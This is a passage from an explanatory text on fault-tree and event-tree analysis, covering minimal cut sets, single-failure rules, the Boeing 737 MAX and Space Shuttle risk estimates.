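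As one remedy, the handbook suggests replacing K2 with "a pair of relays in parallel". This is right only if "parallel" has its block-diagram meaning, that either relay is enough to stop the pump. The contacts have to be wired in series, like two shut-off valves in one pipe. If they were wired in parallel, either could keep the pump running by sticking closed, and a rupture would be more likely than before. If the contacts are in series and failures are independent, the probability of a rupture falls to about 0.000005, nearly all of it from the tank itself.

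Vesely and colleagues see a more serious design error in having the timer monitor the controls instead of the pressure. They would replace the timer with a relief valve. Overpumping could then cause a rupture only if the relief valve also failed, whatever had kept the pump running. This puts an AND gate near the top of the tree, which they recommend as a general design principle.

### A different accident in the same tank

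In a request for a fault tree, "failure of the pressure tank" could mean a rupture or a lack of pressure. If the tank supplies an emergency system and the danger is a lack of pressure, the top event might be "the tank is not at working pressure 60 seconds after the operator presses S1".

The same equipment gives a very different tree. The tank stays below its intended pressure if S1 does not make contact, if K1 does not close and hold, if K2 does not close, or if the pressure switch or the timer opens too early. Any one of these five faults is enough, so the tree for the controls has only OR gates. If each fault had a probability of 0.0001, the controls alone would cause the accident with a probability of about 0.0005.

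The two trees also justify different design changes. The pressure switch and the timer protect the tank from rupture, but in the second tree each adds a way for the accident to happen. Putting a second relay in series with K2 makes a rupture much less likely and a lack of pressure more likely. An analyst who accepted "failure of the pressure tank" as the top event could put both trees under one OR gate, but the resulting probability would be little help in deciding whether to buy the relay.

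Smaller changes in wording can affect what a tree covers too. Without the words "after the start of pumping", the first tree would also have to include a tank that corrodes through while idle.

### Translating between the two diagrams

A reliability block diagram for the first accident shows what must work to prevent a rupture. The tank must hold at normal pressure, and each switch or relay must open when it should.

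```
                             +-------[ Pressure switch ]-------+
   IN ---[ Tank ]---[ K2 ]---+                                 +--- OUT
                             +---[ S1 ]---[ K1 ]---[ Timer ]---+
```

As with the fire-protection system, turning this into a fault tree swaps "and" and "or": "works" becomes "fails" everywhere, each series arrangement becomes an OR gate and each parallel arrangement an AND gate. The justification is De Morgan's rule, named after the nineteenth-century logician Augustus De Morgan:

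not (A and B) = (not A) or (not B), and not (A or B) = (not A) and (not B).

We can check the first half with two pumps. Either both work, only the first works, only the second works, or neither works. "It is not true that both work" holds in the last three cases, and so does "the first has failed or the second has failed".

In the diagram above, the tank is safe if it holds *and* K2 opens *and* either the pressure switch opens *or* S1, K1 and the timer all open. Negating this from the outside inwards gives a rupture if the tank fails to hold, *or* K2 sticks, *or* both the pressure switch sticks *and* at least one of S1, K1 and the timer fails. Vesely and colleagues reached the same gates by working backwards from the accident. A k-out-of-n arrangement becomes a gate that needs n − k + 1 failures, so if a system needs two of its three parts to work, its gate needs two failures.

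The translation is less straightforward when a part belongs to more than one path, as in the bridge network of two pumps, two coolers and a cross-pipe. The bridge works if any of its four paths works, so it fails if every path contains a failed part. The fault tree is therefore an AND gate over four OR gates, and each of the five parts appears under two of the OR gates. Pump A's failure, for example, is a single event that appears twice. Multiplying probabilities up through the gates as if the two appearances were separate events repeats the error of treating the four paths as independent, and gives a failure probability that is far too low.

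Software can convert a fault tree into a reliability block diagram, or the reverse. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that the result may be harder to follow than the original, even though the two are logically equivalent.

### Forward from an initiating event

Many accidents begin with a disturbance, such as a fire or a burst pipe, that does serious harm only if the safety measures against it fail. Engineers call the disturbance an initiating event and measure its frequency in occurrences per year. A barrier is a safety measure meant to stop an accident even if the other measures fail, and it has some probability of failing when the initiating event occurs. Multiplying the initiating event's frequency by the barrier's probability of failing gives the frequency of the accident. Multiplying two frequencies gives a figure "per year per year", which is not a frequency.

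The gauge at Buncefield stuck about once a week, or roughly 50 times a year. If every stuck gauge would have led to an overflow unless the high-level switch closed the valves, even a switch that failed one time in a hundred would have allowed an overflow about every two years. Whether a barrier is good enough therefore depends on how often it has to work.

A barrier can also be unavailable without being broken. Vesely and colleagues consider a system with a one in a million chance per month of being down because of a hardware failure. If a maintenance check takes it out of service for five minutes a month, it is unavailable for about one ten-thousandth of the time, a hundred times worse. They remark that the best policy in this case may be no maintenance. But the hardware figure may depend on the checks, since without them a failed barrier could go unnoticed until it was needed.

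An event tree starts from an initiating event and runs forward, splitting at each barrier by whether that barrier works. In this example, the first barrier is the fire-protection system described earlier, with two detectors and a pump. Its fault tree gave a probability of 0.069 that no water comes in a fire. Suppose that fires start at a rate of 0.2 a year, and that if no water comes, the fire brigade fails to save the building one time in ten.

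```
                  +--[ Water: 0.931 ]---------------------------------- 0.186 a year
                  |
Fire: 0.2 a year--+
                  |                      +--[ Brigade succeeds: 0.9 ]-- 0.0124 a year
                  +--[ No water: 0.069 ]-+

+--[ Brigade fails: 0.1 ]----- 0.0014 a year
```

The frequency at the end of each branch is the product of the numbers along it. The building burns down about 0.2 × 0.069 × 0.1 = 0.0014 times a year, or roughly once in 700 years. An event tree works forward from one cause to its possible outcomes, including the harmless ones. A fault tree works backward from one accident to its causes, and it can supply the probability at each split in an event tree.

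Each of these probabilities is conditional on everything that has already happened along the branch. Suppose the brigade's hoses draw on the same pump as the building's system. When no water comes from that system, the usual reason is that the pump has failed, and then the brigade has no water either. The building burns down if the pump fails, or if the pump works but both detectors fail and the brigade fails for some other reason. The frequency is 0.2 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02 × 0.1), or about 0.0104 a year. That is about once in 96 years, more than seven times as often as before.

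To catch such connections, analysts develop the fault trees down to the parts that different systems share, then join the trees for each branch under an AND gate. Stamatelatos and colleagues say that a risk assessment of a system as complex as the Space Shuttle can have tens of thousands of these branches and hundreds of fault trees.

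## Minimal cut sets and single points of failure

An analyst can use a finished fault tree to find the system's cut sets, which are sets of basic events that together cause the top event. In the fire-protection system described earlier, the failures of the pump and both detectors form a cut set, though the pump's failure is enough by itself. A cut set is minimal if removing any one event leaves a set that no longer causes the top event. The fire-protection system has two minimal cut sets, {pump} and {smoke detector, heat detector}. The order of a cut set is the number of events in it, and a single point of failure is a minimal cut set of order one.

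Andrews and Lunt note that different engineers will probably draw different trees for the same system failure. Trees with the same logic have the same minimal cut sets, however, so it is better to compare the cut sets than the drawings.

The events in a minimal cut set need not be independent. The gauge and the switch at Buncefield formed a minimal cut set even though poor work by the same contractor could disable both. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (Jahanian, 2025) wrongly treats independence as part of what makes a cut set minimal.

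### An AND gate that one failure defeats

Vesely and colleagues describe two pumps that supply a reactor with water and share one valve. Either pump can supply enough water. An analyst who considers each pump's supply separately might draw this tree:

```
             No water reaches the reactor
                          |
                       [ AND ]
                          |
             +------------+------------+
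             |                         |
       G1: no supply             G2: no supply
        from pump 1               from pump 2
             |                         |
          [ OR ]                    [ OR ]
             |                         |
        +----+----+               +----+----+
        |         |               |         |
        A         C               B         C
     Pump 1     Valve          Pump 2     Valve
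     fails      shut           fails      shut
```

The best-known procedure for finding minimal cut sets is MOCUS ("method for obtaining cut sets"). Rauzy (2003), in *Toward an efficient implementation of the MOCUS algorithm*, credits it to Fussell and Vesely in 1972 and calls it the core of many fault-tree programs. MOCUS replaced the program PREP, which could test every event alone, then every pair, every set of three and so on. This soon becomes impractical, since 300 basic events have about 330 million sets of four.

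MOCUS starts from the top event and repeatedly replaces a gate with its inputs. The inputs of an AND gate go in the same row, because they must all occur. Each input of an OR gate gets its own row, because any one of them is enough. When only basic events are left, every row is a cut set.

| Step | Rows in the list |
|---|---|
| Start | TOP |
| Replace TOP, an AND gate | G1, G2 |
| Replace G1, an OR gate | A, G2; C, G2 |
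| Replace G2, an OR gate | A, B; A, C; C, B; C, C |

The last row, "C, C", contains the same event twice, so it is just {C}. The four cut sets are then {A, B}, {A, C}, {C, B} and {C}. The analyst crosses out {A, C} and {C, B} because both contain C, which is a cut set by itself. The minimal cut sets are {C} and {A, B}.

So one failure can cause the accident even though the top gate is an AND gate. Both supplies must fail, but one shut valve stops both. Putting AND gates near the top of a tree, as advised earlier, therefore removes single points of failure only if no single event can make every branch under the gate fail.

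A shared event is harder to spot in a larger system. Andrews and Lunt give the example of a gas-leak system with two detectors of different types, either of which can signal a computer. The computer then makes a relay cut the power to three valves, two of which isolate the leak while the third releases the trapped gas to be burned off. As a backup, an alarm prompts an operator to cut the power with a push button. The power stays on only if both the relay and the push button fail to cut it. But the alarm also depends on the computer, so a computer failure both stops the relay from cutting the power and leaves the operator unaware of the leak.

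Their tree has eight minimal cut sets. Four are single failures, one for the computer and one for each of the three valves. The other four are pairs. One pair is the failure of both detectors, and the other three combine stuck relay contacts with a failure of the alarm, the operator or the push button. The operator is a backup for the relay contacts but not for the computer.

If none of the basic events in a path set occurs, the top event cannot occur. A path set is minimal if removing any event from it would break this guarantee. The two-pump system has two minimal path sets, {A, C} and {B, C}, so water flows if the valve is open and at least one pump runs. These are the paths across the reliability block diagram. A single point of failure belongs to every minimal path set because every path passes through it. To find the path sets, an analyst can swap the AND and OR gates, replace each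 failure with its absence, and run MOCUS on the result.

### Why large trees have millions of cut sets

If an accident requires ten barriers to fail, and each barrier can fail in four ways, the fault tree needs only 40 basic events, ten OR gates and one AND gate. But it has 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, minimal cut sets, because each cut set combines one way for each barrier to fail. Vesely and colleagues report a real tree with 299 basic events and 324 gates that had more than 64 million cut sets.

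Extra detail has the same effect on a smaller scale. The simplified tree for the pressure tank in the previous section has five minimal cut sets. The handbook's fuller tree for the same equipment has 29, because it lists several possible causes for most of the component failures.

Programs usually deal with this by discarding cut sets above a certain order. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 kept only single and double failures when it calculated the effect of independent failures, and examined larger sets only for shared causes. This works if small cut sets account for most of the risk. Vesely and colleagues warn that discarding the larger sets leaves no way to determine their total probability, which can matter a great deal. If each of the 40 events in the ten-barrier example has an independent probability of 0.1, each cut set has a probability of one in ten billion, but the accident has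 a probability of about one in 43,000. A program that kept only sets of up to three events would discard every cut set in this example and list no way for the accident to happen.

A binary decision diagram avoids listing the cut sets. The analyst, or more often a program, goes through the basic events in a fixed order and follows one branch if an event has occurred and another if it has not. For the two pumps, the analyst first checks whether the valve is shut. If it is, there is no water, whatever the state of the pumps. If it is open, the analyst checks pump 1, and pump 2 matters only if pump 1 has failed. The earlier solution of the bridge network used the same step, with one case for a working cross-pipe and one for a failed one.

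The diagram stays small because it merges branches that have the same continuation. In the ten-barrier example, the program checks the first barrier's four events until it finds one that has occurred, then moves to the same test for the second barrier, whichever event it found. If none of the four has occurred, the first barrier has held and there is no accident. The diagram needs only 40 tests, one for each basic event, to represent all 1,048,576 cut sets without listing them.

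How well this works depends on the order of the questions. Suppose a system has ten pumps, each with its own backup, and fails if any pump and its backup both fail. Asking about each pump and then immediately about its backup gives a diagram with 20 questions. Asking about all ten main pumps before any of the backups gives one with 2,046, because the diagram has to keep track of every combination of failed pumps. In *Fault Tree Analysis*, a survey of over 150 papers, Ruijters and Stoelinga (2015) say that binary decision diagrams are usually faster than methods like MOCUS, but that their size grows exponentially in the worst case. Even checking whether a given order is the best one is computationally very hard. They also doubt a published claim to find all minimal cut sets in time proportional to the number of basic events. They are surely right, since a tree with 40 basic events can have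 over a million minimal cut sets, and a program needs at least one step to list each of them.

### Fewer failures do not always mean more risk

Programs normally list the smallest cut sets first, which is a rough way to rank them by probability. If every part fails independently with probability 0.001, a single failure has a probability of one in a thousand, a pair one in a million and a triple one in a billion. But real parts have different failure probabilities. Two independent failures with a probability of one in a thousand each have a one in a million chance of occurring together, which makes the pair a thousand times more likely to cause the accident than a single failure with a probability of one in a billion.

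Cut sets of the same order can also carry different risks. Jahanian works through an industrial shutdown system with seven minimal cut sets, all pairs, so an engineer could not use order to decide which to address first. The least likely pair to fail together, a logic unit and a relay, has a probability of about 0.00000000027. The most likely, two valves, has a probability of about 0.000043, roughly 160,000 times higher, and accounts for about 95 percent of the system's failure probability.

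One advantage of order over probability is that an analyst can count failures without knowing how likely they are. A few thousand tests can show whether a part fails about one time in a thousand, but no practical number of tests can show that it fails one time in a billion. If the single failure above actually had a probability of one in ten thousand, it would be a hundred times more likely than the pair.

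### Rules that count failures

Vesely and colleagues point out that a design rule against single failures is equivalent to requiring that the fault tree have no minimal cut set of order one. Several regulators have such a rule, but they differ over what counts as one failure and which failures to exclude.

The *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, in the US Code of Federal Regulations, define a single failure as an occurrence that leaves a component unable to perform its safety functions. If one occurrence causes several failures, they count as one. So a burst pipe that floods two pumps is a single failure, although a tree that lists only the pumps would show a cut set of order two. To use the rule properly, an analyst has to look for any single cause that could produce all the events in a larger cut set.

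The criteria apply this test to particular systems, such as the protection system, which shuts down the reactor and must still work after any single failure. The protection system must also keep its minimum redundancy when one channel is out of service, unless it can be shown in some other way to be reliable enough. A system with only two channels would lose its redundancy whenever one was out for testing.

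Whether a component is a single point of failure depends on the choice of top event. For example, two separate circuits must connect the plant to the outside grid, but they may share a switchyard. A shared switchyard is a single point of failure if the top event is loss of outside power. It is not one if the top event is loss of all power, because the plant must also have its own supply, which must survive a single failure too.

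The rule has a gap for passive components, such as pipes, which work without moving or switching. In electrical systems, designers must assume that any one passive component can fail. For fluid systems, the text in force in August 2026 still describes the conditions for considering such failures as "under development", more than 50 years after the criteria first appeared. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposed rule that follows an executive order of May 2025, would relax the criteria as a whole by letting applicants deviate from them without an exemption and propose alternatives based on risk. It seems an applicant could then defend a single point of failure by arguing that it is unlikely enough to fail.

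Aviation has moved the other way. The main US rule on aircraft systems, 14 CFR 25.1309, long did not include the ban on single failures, which appeared only in the guidance described earlier. An amendment that took effect in September 2024 added the ban to the rule, which now requires that a catastrophic failure condition be both extremely improbable and not the result of a single failure. European rules already had both requirements. The US rule still does not cover the strength of the aircraft's structure, and the FAA had classified the jackscrew nut on Flight 261 as structure.

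The amended rule also covers pairs of failures that are catastrophic together if one of them could stay hidden for more than one flight. Once the hidden failure has occurred, the aircraft may fly for weeks with only one more failure needed for disaster. Tank 912 at Buncefield was in the same position while its switch was out of action. The manufacturer must show that further protection is impractical and that the catastrophe would still be "remote" once the hidden failure had occurred, which FAA guidance puts at about one in 100,000 per flight hour. For each failure that the crew would notice, the hidden failures that could combine with it must have a total probability of no more than one in a thousand. The rule thus uses both order and probability, and treats pairs that include a hidden failure more strictly than other pairs.

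NASA expresses the same idea as failure tolerance. A system that tolerates one failure has no minimal cut set of order one, and a system that tolerates two has none of order one or two. NASA's 2017 human-rating requirements, NPR 8705.2C, require crewed spacecraft to tolerate at least one failure without a catastrophe, and a safety analysis determines where more tolerance is necessary. Designers may not count emergency equipment towards this. The main structure and the walls of pressure vessels are exempt if they meet approved standards and safety margins, because duplicating them is impractical. NASA's rules for payloads on the International Space Station are stricter. They count operator errors as well as failures towards the order of a cut set, and require that no two failures, two errors, or one of each can cause a catastrophe.

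### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAXs, Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, crashed on 29 October 2018 and 10 March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. On both flights, software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down. MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, seemed too high. Each aircraft had two sensors for this angle, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them during any given flight.

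Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found in its October 2019 final report on the Lion Air crash that a repair shop had miscalibrated the left sensor, so it read about 21 degrees too high. Mechanics installed it the day before the crash, and the investigators could not establish that anyone had tested it properly afterwards. MCAS could act only with the wing flaps up and the autopilot off, which are ordinary flying conditions rather than failures. One false reading was therefore enough to make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly.

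The faulty sensor alone was not enough to cause the crash. The plane had flown with the same faulty sensor the previous evening, and MCAS had pushed its nose down then too. That crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, switched off the motor that moves the stabilizer and landed safely. But they did not fully record what had happened, so the next crew did not know. On Flight 610, the captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, who did not counter it strongly enough. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals.

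The Ethiopian crew switched off the stabilizer motor, as Boeing had advised after the first crash. But the engines were still at take-off power, and the plane was going too fast for the crew to turn the stabilizer by hand. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Ethiopia's final report, in December 2022, attributed the false reading to an electrical fault, but the NTSB and its French counterpart thought a bird had probably struck the sensor. The NTSB accepted that MCAS was a cause but said the report gave too little attention to the crew's actions.

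Whether the sensor is a single point of failure depends on the top event. If the top event is "MCAS pushes the nose down when it should not", one false sensor reading is a minimal cut set of order one. If the top event is the loss of the aircraft, the crew must also fail to regain control, so the order is at least two. The No Miracles rule does not justify leaving the crew out, because a crew that counters a fault is a barrier, not a lucky accident.

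However, the second failure was far from independent of the first. The false reading also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, and made the two pilots' instruments disagree about speed and altitude. The crew had to diagnose MCAS while dealing with these problems. The risk of an accident therefore depends on the probability that a crew loses control *given* a false reading, and crews lost control on two of the three flights described here. Three flights are too few to estimate that probability, but two losses in three would be unlikely if it were very small. Under the nuclear definition, which counts several failures from one occurrence as one, each crash arguably resulted from a single failure. But this stretches a definition written for equipment, and the crew who landed safely are good evidence against that conclusion.

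In September 2019, the NTSB reported that Boeing had rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as no worse than "major", two grades below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognize and correct the problem. The simulator tests behind this rating pushed the nose down without simulating a false sensor reading, so the pilots did not face the other warnings that such a reading would set off. The rating meant that the ban on catastrophic single failures did not apply. A rule against cut sets of order one gives no protection if the analyst adds a human barrier and assumes that it always works.

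The FAA allowed the aircraft to fly again in November 2020 with new software. MCAS now compares both sensors and switches itself off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and pilots can always counter it by pulling back on the control column. False readings can now trigger MCAS only if both sensors are wrong in roughly the same way. However, a single faulty sensor can now disable MCAS, the same trade-off as in a shutdown system that needs both of its channels to agree. The regulators accepted this because the aircraft can fly and land safely without MCAS.

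## From cut sets to probabilities and importance measures

The system of two pumps and a shared valve has two minimal cut sets, {valve} and {pump 1, pump 2}. Suppose that each pump fails with probability 0.1 and the valve is shut with probability 0.01, all independently. Both pumps fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the two cut sets are equally likely. The rule for "A or B" then gives the exact probability that no water reaches the reactor:

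0.01 + 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0199.

An analyst who works up through the gates of the tree gets an answer that is 40 percent too low. The supply from each pump fails if that pump fails or the valve is shut, which has probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.109. Multiplying the two failure probabilities at the AND gate gives 0.109² = 0.0119.

This would be right if each pump had its own valve. With one shared valve, the failure of the first supply is evidence that the valve is shut, in which case the second supply has failed too. The probability that the second supply fails, given that the first has, is about 0.18 instead of 0.109, and 0.109 × 0.18 gives roughly the correct answer of 0.0199. Multiplying gate probabilities is safe only if the basic events are independent and none of them appears under more than one gate.

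### Adding up the cut sets

The general method is inclusion-exclusion. If Q₁, Q₂ and Q₃ are the probabilities of three cut sets, then

P(top event) = Q₁ + Q₂ + Q₃ − P(1 and 2) − P(1 and 3) − P(2 and 3) + P(1 and 2 and 3).

With n cut sets the formula has 2ⁿ − 1 terms. The handbook's full tree for the pressure tank, with its 29 cut sets, would need more than 500 million. Programs therefore often use one of two shortcuts. The rare-event approximation just adds up the cut sets and ignores the overlaps:

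P(top event) ≈ Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₙ.

The minimal-cut upper bound treats the cut sets as if they were independent of each other:

P(top event) ≤ 1 − (1 − Q₁) × (1 − Q₂) × … × (1 − Qₙ).

For the two pumps, the sum gives 0.02 and the bound gives 0.0199, which is exact because the two cut sets share no parts. Cut sets that share parts tend to occur together, which makes it less likely that at least one occurs, so the bound is too high. In the bridge network of two pumps, two coolers and a cross-pipe, with every failure probability at 0.1, the exact answer is 0.0215, the bound gives 0.0219 and the sum gives 0.0220. As Jahanian points out, this ordering is guaranteed only for coherent systems.

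Both shortcuts work well only when failures are rare. If three independent cut sets each have a probability of 0.4, adding the probabilities gives 1.2, which is impossible for a probability. The true value is 1 − 0.6³ = 0.784.

The upper bound gives the right probability in this example, but it can be far too high in others. Suppose the three cut sets share one event with probability 0.5, and each also needs an event of its own with probability 0.8. Each cut set still has probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the bound is still 0.784. But the accident cannot happen without the shared event, so its probability is at most 0.5. The exact figure is 0.5 × (1 − 0.2³) = 0.496. Jahanian recommends factoring out any event that belongs to every cut set and applying the bound to the rest, which gives the exact answer here.

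Cutting the inclusion-exclusion formula short does not help either. Jahanian argues that the single terms add up to at least as much as the pairs, the pairs to at least as much as the triples, and so on. This is true of rare failures but not in general. For ten independent cut sets at 0.4, the single terms add up to 4 and the pairs to 7.2, so stopping after the pairs gives a "probability" of −3.2. The true value is 0.994. (His conclusion that the simple sum is never too low is correct, but it needs a different proof.)

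Arguments about AI catastrophe often use probabilities of 0.4 or more, so formulas made for rare failures do not suit them. These arguments usually have few enough events to calculate the overall probability exactly, by listing the cases or with a binary decision diagram.

### Which part matters most

An importance measure says how much a basic event contributes to, or could change, the probability of the top event. Three are in common use:

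- Birnbaum importance = P(top event | the part has failed) − P(top event | the part works)
- Fussell-Vesely importance = P(some cut set containing the part's failure has occurred) / P(top event)
- Risk achievement worth = P(top event | the part has failed) / P(top event)

If pump 1 has failed, the water stops with probability 0.109, because either a failure of pump 2 or a shut valve is then enough to stop it. If pump 1 works, only a shut valve can stop the water, with probability 0.01. If the valve is shut, the water certainly stops. If the valve is open, the water stops only if both pumps fail, which has probability 0.01.

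| Measure | Pump 1 | Valve |
|---|---|---|
| Birnbaum importance | 0.109 − 0.01 = 0.099 | 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 |
| Fussell-Vesely importance | 0.01 / 0.0199 = 0.50 | 0.01 / 0.0199 = 0.50 |
| Risk achievement worth | 0.109 / 0.0199 = 5.5 | 1 / 0.0199 = 50 |

Birnbaum importance measures how much the risk changes for a given change in a part's failure probability. Lowering the valve's failure probability by 0.005 lowers the risk by 0.99 × 0.005, or about 0.005. The same reduction for a pump lowers the risk by only about 0.0005.

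But a reduction of 0.005 halves the valve's failure probability and hardly changes the pump's. Fussell-Vesely importance measures how much of the present risk involves each part, and it is equal for the valve and the pump. Halving either one's failure probability lowers the risk from 0.0199 to about 0.015. An engineer looking for improvements should therefore compare the costs of halving each probability.

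Risk achievement worth is more useful for deciding what to guard or take out of service. While pump 1 is out for repair, the risk is 5.5 times its usual level. With the valve shut, it is 50 times the usual level because no water gets through.

The measures can disagree much more than this. In the pressure tank described earlier, the pressure switch contributes to less than 0.1 percent of the probability of a rupture, so buying a better one would be a waste of money. But if the switch is stuck, a rupture becomes about 5.6 times more likely. It therefore makes sense to keep the existing switch and continue testing it.

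The two pumps and the valve have Fussell-Vesely values of 0.50 each, which add up to 1.5 because both pumps belong to the same cut set, so the values are not shares of the risk. Ranking by accident scenario avoids most of this double counting. In *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, Hamlin, Canga and colleagues attributed 31 percent of the risk of losing a shuttle and its crew to strikes by micrometeoroids and debris in orbit, 13 percent to catastrophic failure of a main engine, and 10 percent to debris that hits the shuttle during ascent. The top ten scenarios made up 74 percent. Ascent debris had ranked first in the previous version of the model. NASA had since reduced the loss of foam from the fuel tank and added inspection, repair and rescue in orbit, which lowered the estimate for ascent debris from 1 in 250 flights to 1 in 840.

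### Layers of protection

Process-safety engineers often use a shorter calculation called layer-of-protection analysis. The analyst calculates the frequency of only the event-tree branch on which every barrier fails, and compares it with the company's target.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the level controller on a petrol tank fails once in ten years and lets the tank keep filling. An operator who hears a high-level alarm fails to stop the flow one time in ten, and an automatic shutdown system fails one time in a hundred. The tank then overflows

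0.1 a year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year,

or once in 10,000 years. If the target is once in 100,000 years, the company needs either a shutdown system that is ten times better or another barrier that fails no more than one time in ten.

The method counts a barrier only if it is independent of the initiating event and of the other barriers. If the alarm relies on the same gauge that gave the controller a false reading, it will not sound, and the operator's response cannot be counted as a barrier. The estimate then rises to 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year, a hundred times the target. The control-room alarms at Buncefield also depended on the stuck gauge, so an analyst there should have counted only the high-level switch.

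The failure probability of a barrier like the shutdown system depends heavily on how soon someone notices a fault. A hidden fault lasts on average for half the time between tests, so a part with failure rate λ, tested every τ hours, is out of action about λτ/2 of the time. In Jahanian's shutdown system, a sensor fails at a rate of 0.05 per million hours and a relay at 0.06. The sensor's faults stay hidden until the next test, and tests are four years apart, whereas the relay's faults show at once and take eight hours to repair. The sensor is therefore out of action for about 1,800 times as long as the relay, although it fails slightly less often.

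Multiplying by λτ/2 assumes that initiating events are rare compared with tests. Suppose a switch develops a hidden fault once in 50 years and has a test every year, so that it is out of action 1 percent of the time. If the gauge sticks once in ten years, an overflow once in 1,000 years is about right. If the gauge sticks once a week, the multiplication gives an overflow every two years. But each hidden fault causes at most one overflow before someone finds it, so overflows cannot happen more than about once in 50 years. (The earlier figure of one every two years for Buncefield assumed a switch that fails afresh on one demand in a hundred.)

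### Two parts with the same unknown failure probability

So far each failure probability has been a known number. In practice analysts are often unsure of it, and parts of the same make have the same true failure probability. Suppose that for two identical parts this probability is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. If it is 0.1, both parts fail with probability 0.01, and if it is 0.9, both fail with probability 0.81. The probability that both fail is the average of these, 0.41. Multiplying the average failure probability of each part, 0.5, by itself gives only 0.25.

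Suppose two parts have the same failure probability, which is either 0.9 or 0.1, and an analyst considers both figures equally likely. If the first part fails, the analyst should raise the probability that the true figure is 0.9 from 50 to 90 percent. The probability that the second part fails is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, up from 0.5. This holds even if the parts are in different countries and share no physical cause of failure, such as a flood. The failures would be independent only for someone who knew the true figure. George Apostolakis and Stan Kaplan warned in 1981 against treating such failures as independent when the figure is uncertain, and risk analysts now call the effect the state-of-knowledge correlation.

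In general, if p is the shared failure probability, then

P(both fail) = (average of p)² + variance of p,

where the variance measures how spread out the possible values are. In the example this is 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41. Multiplying averages is therefore always too optimistic about redundant parts, unless p is known exactly. For parts in series it is too pessimistic. At least one of the two parts fails with probability 0.59, whereas treating them as independent gives 0.75.

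The effect can be large even for reliable parts. Analysts often describe their uncertainty about a small probability with a lognormal distribution, which is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale. If its 95th percentile is ten times its median, the probability that two redundant parts both fail is about seven times the product of their average failure probabilities. For three parts, it is about 360 times the product. A computer simulation can correct for this by drawing one value of p in each run and using it for all the identical parts. The same applies to an argument with six uncertain premises if they all depend on one unknown.

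Averaging too early also causes errors when the shared quantity is the time since the last test. Jahanian's earlier figure of 0.000043 for a pair of valves is the square of one valve's average failure probability. If technicians test both valves on the same day each year, both are most likely to be faulty just before the next test, and the correct average for the pair is about 0.000057. Testing them six months apart lowers it to about 0.000036, with no extra work.

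### The Space Shuttle's estimates and its record

NASA flew the Space Shuttle 135 times between 1981 and 2011 and lost two shuttles with their crews. Challenger broke up during launch in January 1986, on the 25th flight, after hot gas burned through the O-ring seals in a joint of a solid-fuel booster. Columbia broke up on its way home in 2003 because foam from the external fuel tank had punctured its wing. Estimates of the risk per flight had differed by a factor of more than a thousand.

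| Estimate | Chance of losing a shuttle on one flight |
|---|---|
| NASA management, early 1980s | 1 in 100,000 |
| J. H. Wiggins Co., 1982 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Working engineers, early 1980s | about 1 in 100 |
| R. K. Weatherwax, 1983 | about 1 in 35 |
| NASA's first in-house risk assessment, 1995 | 1 in 131 |
| NASA's revised assessment, 1998 | 1 in 234 |
| NASA's full assessment, 2009 | 1 in 85 |
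| Actual record, 1981–2011 | 2 in 135, or about 1 in 68 |

The management and engineering figures come from the physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident. At management's figure of 1 in 100,000, the chance of losing two or more shuttles in 135 flights would have been less than one in a million. At 1 in 1,000 it would have been just under 1 percent, and at the engineers' figure of 1 in 100, about 39 percent. The record therefore all but rules out management's figure and fits the engineers' well.

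The low figures were assumed rather than derived from data. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989), the Wiggins study noted that other solid-fuel rockets had failed catastrophically once in every 34 to 59 launches. The committee overseeing the study decided that the shuttle's boosters were more reliable and assumed a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 for each, with 1 in 10,000 as an alternative. For a shuttle with two boosters, 1 in 1,000 each gives a risk of 1 in 500 from the boosters alone, which is worse than the study's overall range, perhaps because the study rounded to powers of ten. A 1983 study for the Air Force criticized the "arbitrary assignment of risk levels" and put the boosters' failure rate at around 1 in 100.

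In 1985, NASA's Johnson Space Center put the probability that a booster's case or joints would fracture at 1 in 100,000. Five weeks after the Challenger accident, NASA's chief engineer told Congress that this was still about the right level of risk, and added that it was "our design objective". He seems to have treated a design target as an estimate of the actual risk.

NASA also had some reason to distrust calculated probabilities. The early Apollo study that discouraged it from using them had estimated a less than 5 percent chance of landing someone on the moon and bringing them back, IEEE Spectrum reports. Six of the seven attempts succeeded, and the crew of the failed one returned alive.

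*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin 2011) used NASA's then-latest model to recalculate the risk at earlier points in the programme, and put the first flight's chance of killing its crew at about 1 in 12. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman 2011) gives slightly different figures, taken from a newspaper report of the study: 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next sixteen. At those rates, NASA should have expected to lose two or three shuttles in the first 25 flights. It lost one, but the chance of losing no more than one was about 25 percent, so this is only weak evidence that the retrospective figures are too high.

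According to Hamlin, the risk barely fell over those 25 flights because nobody dealt with its main causes. Successful flights did not make the joints safer. The redesign after Challenger cut the risk by about 40 percent. Later, NASA stopped using Freon to apply the tank's foam, more debris hit the shuttle, and the risk rose by about 80 percent. Changes after Columbia cut it by about 35 percent. By 2011 the risk was about 1 in 90.

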